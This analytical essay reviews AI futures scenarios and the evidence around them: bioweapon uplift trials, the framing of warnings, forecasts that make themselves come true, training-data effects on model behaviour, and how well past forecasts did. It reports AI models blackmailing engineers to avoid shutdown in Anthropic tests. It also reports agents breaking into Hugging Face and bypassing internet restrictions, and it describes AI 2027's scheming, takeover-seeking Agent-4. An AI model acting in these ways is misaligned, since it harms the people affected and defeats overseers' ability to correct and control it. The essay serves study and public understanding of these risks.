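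According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report, the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI was probably infeasible, and participants consistently preferred resilience, meaning more vaccines and treatments, partnerships with companies, and better detection of threats. Shenk and colleagues' own key findings are less definite: participants varied in their judgements on whether to restrict models or pursue dangerous groups. ThinkTankWeekly also mentions a persistent debate about this choice and a need for both approaches.

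There are good reasons to prefer resilience. Vaccines and early warning help no matter who released the virus, and they also protect against natural pandemics, so the money isn't wasted if the AI threat never comes. But the scenario probably steers participants toward this answer, because it begins after containment has failed. Participants who started a year earlier, before the virus existed, might have cared more about limiting access to the model.

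The two approaches also depend on each other. Limits on AI models can give governments time to build vaccine factories and warning systems, but only if the limits are in place before somebody publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download. Resilience depends on how quickly medicines reach people. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the virus spread.

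International institutions are not ready to do much of this work. NTI (2025), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, gave a scenario about AI and biology to senior figures from government, industry, universities and think tanks at the Munich Security Conference. In its report, NTI rejects the popular view that AI must be either fundamentally beneficial or catastrophic, and warns that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, lacks the capabilities and agility to keep up with AI.

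This weakness also matters for one of the hopeful worlds. In dw2's entry, countries agree to let simple AI systems watch for weapons of mass destruction, an idea they take from earlier agreements on independent monitoring of chemical and biological weapons. International inspectors check for chemical weapons, but the biological treaty has no inspectorate, so governments would have to create the biological monitoring that the story treats as already existing.

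### Disease in the "race" ending of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, an AI system acting on its own uses an engineered disease against humanity, but only after it has taken control and no longer needs people.

A reader who doubts that a disease could kill almost everyone has reason to question the last scene but not the rest of the plot, since an AI with that much power would probably have other ways to harm people. Early warning of an outbreak wouldn't help much, because AI would by then be running the laboratories and health agencies that were supposed to respond. The useful decisions come years earlier in the story, when OpenBrain's staff notice the warning signs and could still stop.

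*Viral Uplift* and *AI 2027* therefore support different preparations, although both include an engineered disease. Mengesha and colleagues provisionally rated governments as having more room to improvise in a biological attack than in a loss of control over AI, which also suggests that the two call for different preparations.

### Can AI help people make biological weapons?

The best direct evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). In the trial, 153 people attempted a demanding series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the internet and the others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

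This result counts against scenarios in which a chatbot from 2025 turns an untrained person into a competent virologist. But only four people out of 77 in one group and five out of 76 in the other succeeded. A rough 95 percent range for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points worse to about 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would have nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences.

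Developers' assessments of newer models are more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treats that model as "High" in biology, the level OpenAI uses for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic says in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

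These assessments are consistent with the trial. A company may assign a higher level as a precaution, before anyone has shown that a model helps people in a real laboratory. Anthropic's warning is about groups with money and expertise, whom the trial didn't study. Both companies were judging their own products, so independent tests would be more convincing.

The trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. A better model could make a large difference if the novices failed because the AI gave poor advice when something went wrong, but it might make very little difference if they lacked practical skills that people learn only by doing the work. Nobody had published a comparable trial of 2026 models by early October.

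*Viral Uplift* also assumes an AI that can do more than a helpful chatbot, since its virus is AI-generated. The closest measure of that ability is Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which the company said Mythos 5 had not reached. But RAND usually sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead, and one company's model falling short of the threshold in June 2026 is weak evidence about what several companies' models will be able to do by the end of 2027.

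## Optimistic or cautionary framing

An AI system that masters biology could produce a cure, like Brightmoss in Yass's winning world, or an engineered disease, like the one that ends *AI 2027*. Authors who agree about the technology can therefore still disagree about which future to show. This choice, usually described as one between optimism and pessimism, combines three decisions that an author can make separately.

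### Ending, purpose and action

A scenario's author has to decide whether the story ends well or badly, whether to offer it as a goal, a forecast or a warning, and whether to name anything readers could do.

| Work | Ending | Purpose | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Demonstration* | Good | Goal | Researchers question an AI system and show world leaders its answers |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Human extinction | Forecast | None recommended |
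| *AI 2040* | Good | Recommended path | Governments sign a treaty, inspect chips and make companies publish research |
| *Robot Insurgency* | Open | Practice for officials | Participants suggest their own |

A forecast with a terrible ending also works as a warning, whatever its authors intended. The word "optimistic" adds to the confusion because forecasters often use it to mean that progress will be fast. Sarma and colleagues seem to use it this way when they write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent. In that sense, the race ending of *AI 2027* is extremely optimistic despite its terrible outcome.

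Much of the argument over tone is about only one of the three decisions. For instance, someone who complains that stories about extinction make people give up may accept the ending and want only for the author to add something people can do.

### The case for hope

When the Future of Life Institute announced its contest to give people a future to aim for, it complained that mainstream media mostly show dystopias. Aguirre said on the institute's podcast that fictional dystopias usually begin with a failed attempt at a utopia. He thought people were so used to this plot that they struggled to imagine a world that was simply good.

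The announcement also argued that vivid disasters are easy to imagine, so people may react to the possibility of one and ignore how likely it is. The Future of Life Institute worried that people would then turn against the whole technology.

The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found a reaction like this in 2001. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 loss. The typical answer was $1 if the chance of losing the money was 1 percent and $18 if it was 99 percent. For a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10, so the probability made much less difference to what people would pay.

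The Future of Life Institute doubted that authors could correct this just by adding solutions. Telling people that they can do a lot to reduce a risk doesn't give them a reason to accept any risk. They also need to know what they would gain, and few people had described a good future with AGI in enough detail to tell them.

This argument assumes that turning against the technology would be a mistake. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction want work on it to stop, and they would see widespread opposition as a sensible response to an accurate story.

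### The case for caution

People are unlikely to prevent a danger they have never pictured. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, AI models from several developers faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. One of the company's alignment researchers later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the danger (quoted in Willison (2026)).

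Warnings of this kind are open to the Future of Life Institute's objection. The 96 percent blackmail rate comes from a situation that researchers designed to elicit blackmail. A policymaker who remembers the blackmail but forgets the set-up will probably overestimate how often AI systems behave this way.

Hopeful stories can mislead people in the opposite direction by making hard steps look easy, which was Kokotajlo's complaint about the contest. A warning is less prone to this problem because it can be useful even if it identifies only one way things could go wrong.

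### What experiments with people have found

Psychologists have tested frightening messages, mostly about health, for decades. In *Appealing to Fear*, published in 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from more than 27,000 people in 248 groups. They compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none.

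The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means a typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could protect themselves, and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which frightening messages backfired.

A stricter review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) was less encouraging. It included only experiments that varied both how threatened people felt and how able they felt to respond, and that measured what people did. Few studies qualified. In those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only if people felt able to respond (an effect of 0.31), and making people feel more able to respond changed behaviour only if they felt threatened (0.71).

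Climate change is a closer comparison with AI, because no reader can solve either alone. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries that compared eleven ways of encouraging climate action. Text written to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percent, more than any other method. But when participants could do a tedious task to have trees planted, none of the methods made them do more of it, and several made them do less.

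Hopeful messages can reduce people's motivation to act. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) gave some people an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions and others a pessimistic one. Those who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk and felt less distressed by it, which made them less motivated to help reduce emissions.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. In three experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which worried people much more throughout.

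None of these experiments used a full AGI scenario. A headline takes seconds to read, whereas *AI 2027* takes hours. Most of the studies also measured people's reactions soon after they saw the material. The health studies usually offered people a simple step, such as booking a test, but an ordinary reader of an AGI scenario can do very little about a danger such as a secret data centre.

The finding about people's ability to respond is the most likely to apply to AGI scenarios, because it appears in both reviews and doesn't depend on the particular danger. It suggests that a frightening scenario would change behaviour more among officials, who can fund an inspection team, than among the public. The climate experiment suggests that such a scenario could spread widely and still lead to little effort, so the number of readers is a poor measure of success.

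### Paired endings and the AI Futures Project's new tone

Some authors try to combine hope and caution by writing two endings. *AI 2027* splits into two endings at a committee's vote, and the Centre for Future Generations gave each of its five scenarios two different endings, often one better and one worse. Two endings show readers more clearly than one that the outcome depends on what people do.

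Readers have to find both endings believable, however. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admired *AI 2027* and recommended it widely, but considered the race ending the only realistic one. The reviewer wrote that the slowdown ending contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Readers without that expertise might wrongly treat the two endings as equally likely, which the authors did not.

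The slowdown ending also gives most readers nothing to do, because the people who vote in it are government officials and company representatives. By the standard of the health studies, it gives readers hope but no sense that they can respond.

*AI 2027* (2025) deliberately leaves out advice. A footnote, quoted by a commenter in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, explains that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. The team wrote that it was "emphatically" not doing this and hoped its story would not come true. The AI Futures Project later mentioned in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that it was working on a branch where "everything goes great".

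The AI Futures Project's next big scenario was *AI 2040*, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". It ends well and proposes many actions for governments. The team's expectations had changed much less than the ending, and it reportedly still considered a continued race much more likely than Plan A. In its launch post, the team explains that the two scenarios differ in purpose, one being a forecast and the other a plan.

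*AI 2040* also comes close to what Kokotajlo had asked of the contest's entrants four years earlier, which was to rely on difficult actions rather than good luck. His team's experience suggests that authors can write a hopeful story without becoming more hopeful about the odds, provided they tell readers the odds.

### Can a scenario make itself come true?

A forecast about AI can influence the people who build it. Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of fast progress may speed it up by attracting investors and researchers, while forecasts of slow progress may reduce investment or make people complacent.

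The best-known example is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies later planned their research around that rate. Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. This prophecy was useful because it let suppliers, investors and governments plan for the same future.

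A story about a race could help cause one in the same way. Participants in an online discussion, *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, suggested *Situational Awareness* as an example. In this 2024 series of essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AGI was only a few years away and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

Another contributor to *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* gave *Superintelligence Strategy* as an example. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, argues that states will deter one another from seizing a lead in AI by threatening sabotage. This prediction is useful only if it helps make itself true, because a threat deters only governments that believe it.

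Even warnings can attract people to AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting so many people interested in it. Altman may have been teasing, but a story about the most powerful technology ever invented will interest people who want to own it.

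How much a race story matters depends on what leaders already want. Take the earlier example in which two countries both fear losing control of AI. A country gets 3 if both are careful, 0 if only its rival races, 2 if it races alone, and 1 if both race. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will be careful:

- Being careful is worth 3*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1.

Being careful is the better choice only if *p* is more than one half. If a story lowers a president's estimate of *p* from 60 to 40 percent, the president should switch from being careful to racing. But if racing against a careful rival is worth 4, as in the original version of the example, a country does better by racing no matter what it expects its rival to do, so the story doesn't change the better choice. Race stories are therefore most dangerous when they reach leaders who would otherwise consider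 an agreement.

A reassuring story can do harm too. People in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment became less motivated when they read about progress, and officials who read that AI will be easy to control may put off paying for inspectors. A late date could have the same effect. Someone who sees only the title of *AI 2040* might conclude that superintelligence is far off, although in the scenario it would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

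*AI 2027* can reasonably be defended as an attempt to help people avoid the race it describes. Companies were already racing before the story came out. If everyone who feared a race kept quiet, officials would hear mainly from people who wanted to win one.

Critics have also argued that a story about all-powerful AI makes a good pitch to investors. When a commenter objected that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, Gyges replied in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that someone who leaves for that reason may still share most of the company's assumptions.

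A successful warning is also hard to recognise. Programmers spent years fixing date errors before the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the warnings had been exaggerated. If a scenario about an AI race leads governments to avoid one, it will look like a failed forecast.

### Stories in the training data

AI companies train language models on much of the text on the internet, including scenarios, science fiction and research papers about dangerous AI. If a model learns from this text that AI systems deceive people and resist being shut down, it might do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

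Some readers told the AI Futures Project that it shouldn't have published *AI 2027* for this reason. The team replied that the later stages of training matter much more. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining). Developers then reward it for good answers and for solving problems (post-training). The team pointed out that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator.

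The team also described a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude often cheats on tasks. Claude became more likely to cheat. Ordinary post-training removed most of the effect, although one version kept a slight increase that the researchers didn't explain.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The team made four versions that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary internet text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

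The researchers then gave each model 4,174 dilemmas with one good and one bad option. Claude Opus 4.5 had written these from AI safety texts, including *AI 2027*. In one passage of the story, Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. In the matching dilemma, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals.

| Training text | Bad choices on dilemmas that the invented documents covered | Bad choices on other dilemmas |
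|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training documents about AI clearly affected the models' answers. But the extra bad examples had only a small effect on the dilemmas they covered and none on other dilemmas, while the good examples had a very large effect on both kinds. The second row is also weaker evidence against gloomy stories than it seems, because the filter removed about 9 percent of the documents, including a lot of neutral discussion of AI. The improvement may not have come only from removing the gloomy ones.

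All four versions then went through the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had seen the good examples. Surprisingly, the model that had seen extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. It may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour it has learned to recognise. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples near the end of pretraining instead, some of the harm lasted.

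The numbers support the AI Futures Project's claim that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean". The bad examples came to about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and a 50,000-word scenario has roughly 67,000. The researchers therefore added the equivalent of about 80,000 scenarios to raise the rate of bad choices by six percentage points. The AI Futures Project allowed for one exception, that a future AI system might identify with the one in its story if the story turned out to be eerily accurate.

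Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, and their models were too weak to carry out a long task. A model that picks the good option in a multiple-choice question might still behave badly on such a task.

### Tests on larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good examples, another on 230,000 of the bad ones and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, but left out the usual safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

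On the multiple-choice dilemmas, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly behaved about equally well, and both did as well as or better than the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the models carried out tasks, they did not differ significantly on average.

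OpenAI's researchers described these as early negative results. They suggested that 340 million tokens might have been too few, or that the documents might work better earlier in training. The results are still strong evidence against the idea that a model will simply copy the behavior in whatever stories it was trained on.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed people in a test. Almost all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the test Claude was working on its own with software tools. The researchers think that Claude took the situation for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

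A reader of the AI Futures Project's reply accepted that post-training usually dominates but thought that a model might revert to the characters it had learned from text in situations unlike its training. A superintelligence would face many such situations, so the team's answer about Claude's everyday behaviour is less reassuring than it sounds.

Anthropic then trained models on documents about the values it wants Claude to have and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Smaller-scale tests suggested the improvement lasted through later training.

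Anthropic publicly claimed more than this evidence supports. Euronews (2026) quoted the company as saying that "the original source of the behaviour" was internet text portraying AI as evil. The experiment shows that good stories help, but they might help whatever the cause of the problem. To show that evil AI characters were the cause, researchers would have to train a similar model on text without such characters. Tice and colleagues came closest to doing this, but they used much smaller models, and their filter also removed a lot of other text.

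Anthropic also improved its post-training by teaching Claude to give thoughtful advice to people with ethical dilemmas, which cut bad behaviour across three tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test, but admits that its checks can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

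Early reading and later training may be less separate than the dispute suggests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values, so what a model has already read can affect what it learns from post-training.

### What authors and AI companies can do

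The AI Futures Project thinks companies should clean their training data rather than ask authors to stop writing about dangerous AI. It likens asking authors to stop to begging people not to write about Death Valley while locked in a car that chooses its destination from everything people have ever written. Authors who stopped would no longer warn human readers, and thousands of older stories would remain.

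The Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that filtering harmful examples out of training data works only if it catches roughly 90 percent of them. If filtering left a model knowing nothing about misaligned AI, the model would be less useful to researchers who study the subject. Companies could also label bad stories as bad, so that a model learns to recognise similar ones without a label.

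Another option is to add stories about AI systems that behave well. Transformer mentions a $5,000 grant to an organisation that wanted to run an "AI fiction publishing house" for this purpose. For some of their experiments, Tice and colleagues used stories from Hyperstition, a group that had collected hundreds of thousands of this kind.

The documents that worked best in Tice and colleagues' main experiment described worlds with dangers in them. In many, an AI system considers deceiving people or avoiding a shutdown, then decides against it. The models trained on these documents made far fewer bad choices than the model trained on almost no text about AI.

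## How scenarios have fared and what they change

Readers can now compare parts of two detailed stories about the approach to AGI with what happened. *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, covers 2022 to 2026, and *AI 2027* begins in mid-2025. It is harder to find out whether scenarios and exercises have led anyone to make better decisions, because people rarely record what they would have done without them.

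### What 2026 Looks Like

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the fullest outside assessment of Kokotajlo's story. Its author picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded each one:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

More than half of the predictions were right, but the share fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. Some decline is to be expected in a story where each year builds on guesses about the year before. The grades are rough, since the assessor spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

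A simple count also gives the same credit to a precise prediction as to one that could hardly have failed. "The hype is building", for example, counted as a prediction for 2022. Collier went through the whole story with Kokotajlo in early 2026, and the two sources together allow a rough sorting:

| Verdict | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Specific hit | The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
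| Specific hit | In 2023, AI revenue can repay training costs within a year or so | Training cost over $100 million, and OpenAI was earning more than $2 billion a year by December |
| Right event, wrong year | The United States and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | The fight began in 2022 |
| Vague hit | The age of the AI assistant dawns in 2026 | Assistants became popular, but the story set no threshold |
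| Miss | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| Miss | Companies train AI agents on games such as Diplomacy | They used mathematics, coding and web research |
| Miss | By 2026, American liberals and conservatives use separate technology | Most still share the same platforms |

Careful readers can grade the same prediction differently. The story said of the AI models of 2024 that "we don't see anything substantially bigger", and the 2025 assessment counted this among the story's most impressive predictions. Collier pointed out that companies did train some bigger models that year. Both can be right, depending on how much bigger a model must be to count as "substantially bigger".

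The technical predictions did better than those about society. Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories, but denies that he generally overestimates how fast the physical world will change. He had predicted no self-driving cars, and far fewer chatbot users than there turned out to be. His defence of his propaganda prediction is less convincing. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but also that AI propaganda might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone realising. Nobody could grade a prediction on those terms, so it should count as a miss.

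This pattern is a reason for caution about *AI 2027*, whose second half is largely about governments, spies and robot factories. Kokotajlo thinks his record should raise people's trust in the newer story by an amount that is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". People also remember his 2021 story partly because it predicted well. A stricter test would compare it with everything that equally well-informed people predicted in 2021, including the forgotten stories.

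### The pace of AI 2027

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of real AI progress with the pace in its scenario. If a rise in a test score takes 12 months in the scenario but 16 months in reality, progress is at 75 percent of the scenario's pace.

The overall result was about 65 percent, but it depended on how the team combined 15 separate predictions. Counting every prediction equally gave an average of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and the team thought equal counting gave that subject too much weight. It instead grouped the predictions by subject and then combined the groups, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* links to a spreadsheet that lets readers try other methods.

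Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was among the slowest compared with the predictions in AI 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The scenario had the best AI system solving 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best real systems solved about 75 percent that summer. Flaws in the test may explain some of the gap. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 percent of the set, so 85 percent may have been close to the highest score that correct code could earn.

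In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing both numbers by the 65 percent figure gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it changed the estimate to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 percent. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier result, though AI may have sped up. The team had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slow, and about computing power in late 2025. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when the story began, which made progress on that measure look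 slower. The least accurate prediction was about how much the public was thinking about AI. The survey used to measure this showed no increase, and the team wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure.

The same people wrote the predictions, chose which ones to grade, and estimated things outsiders can't see, such as how much AI speeds up work inside companies. They have been open about their methods, but an independent grader might have chosen differently at each step. AI Digest's public survey of predictions about AI progress in 2025 could be a useful comparison, though the AI Futures Project also helped produce the analysis of it, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

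A scenario could get the pace of progress right, down to every test score, and still be wrong about who controls AI or whether it is safe. One reader of the first grading pointed out that, until something goes wrong, nobody can score a claim that a model is aligned.

### The authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and had moved to about 2030 by the time Lifland recorded episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). Lifland said in that episode that his own dates had moved one to three years later.

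The team now mainly forecasts the "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder in the original forecast. A company reaches it when it would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The medians for this milestone changed quickly:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
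| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the change in April mainly by new results from METR. AI's time horizon was doubling about every four months, faster than the five and a half months they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his judgement of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

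The team's model depends heavily on such judgements. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the model has 33 adjustable numbers, and that changing just the one that controls whether growth in time horizons speeds up could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

By August the team had added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second is easy to follow in its simplest form:

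1. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at AI companies work twice as fast with AI, so the extra speed is 1.
2. He expects an automated coder to make coding 20 times faster, so the extra speed has to reach 19.
3. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings.
4. At five months per doubling, this takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

The starting speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about four times. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

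All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which struck him. He supplied the most important numbers for each, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached it. Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Their ranges remain wide, and Lifland gives a 10 percent chance that the automated coder arrives after October 2070.

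The August forecasts also assume that companies move as fast as is technically possible. The team had been unclear about this before and decided to exclude government slowdowns. Within weeks, the largest AI company had stopped some of its training. If the automated coder arrives after November 2027, critics and the team could therefore dispute whether the forecast was wrong.

### AI 2027's plot and the events of 2026

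The AI Futures Project considers the story's account of early 2026, in which AI takes over coding, very accurate. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. This is good evidence that AI now writes most of the code at one company, but weaker evidence for the story's more important claim that AI was making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster by early 2026, because nobody outside the companies can measure the rest of their research.

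Some AI systems also began acting without permission in 2026, but not in the way *AI 2027* describes. In the story, the public learns of Agent-4's secret sabotage only from a leaked memo. The largest real incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, was much more conspicuous. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. The story was right that agents would act without permission and that their developer would be slow to notice. Nothing in the incident shows that the agents had the long-term plans that make Agent-4 dangerous.

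The story did worse on governments. In it, China brings its AI companies together and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened and calls the section a miss, although the story's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the project's latest figure of seven. The story also gives leading companies security good enough to stop major criminal groups and disloyal employees. The team doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached that level, since their own AI agents can get past their defences. The American government's deepest involvement in the story comes in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to grade that part. The voluntary accord and the talks with China in September 2026 were more public than anything governments do in the story at this stage.

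The most interesting difference from *AI 2027* is that a company has already paused training, whereas in the scenario nobody slows down before the committee's vote late in 2027. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it stopped training its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. No government had ordered either pause. Both came well before any company claimed to have automated all its coding, when OpenAI probably gave up less by pausing than it would have in the middle of a takeoff.

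The story's company could also hesitate because it was well ahead of its American rivals. *AI 2027* puts the lead at three to nine months, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that the real lead was zero to two months. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's second pause. A vote inside one company would settle much less in a race this close, so this error affects the plot more than a few mispredicted test scores do.

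Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related mistake in *Situational Awareness*. He claimed that secret American methods would leave freely available models far behind, but the best freely available Chinese models were only about three to six months behind and much cheaper. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* counts that claim as wrong, three others as on track, and the remaining four as undecided or too early to judge.

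### Attention and changed decisions

*AI 2027* attracted far more attention than its authors expected. Lifland told AXRP that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. He was pleased that many readers now took fast progress seriously, but disappointed that other people wrote so few good scenarios and detailed replies. When the team later published its forecasting model with Lifland's numbers, journalists attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo, even though a label beside the graph identified them as Lifland's.

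The story reached the White House within weeks. On 15 May 2025, the New York Times published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo. Six days later, Douthat's podcast released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Interesting Times, 2025), in which the US vice-president said he had read Kokotajlo's paper and worried about such things. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same.

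This shows that a scenario can reach a very powerful reader, but there is no sign that it changed his policy. In February 2025, before *AI 2027* came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July, two months after the interview, the administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Vance's worry about China is also the reasoning that leads to disaster in the scenario's race ending. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* responded to the interview by comparing AI with house fires, which became a smaller problem only after people went beyond being aware of the danger and set up fire departments and wrote building codes.

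There is better evidence that scenarios have changed individual careers. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after his 2021 story. Lifland believes some people now enter AI safety because of *AI 2027*, but nobody seems to have counted them or asked what they would otherwise have done.

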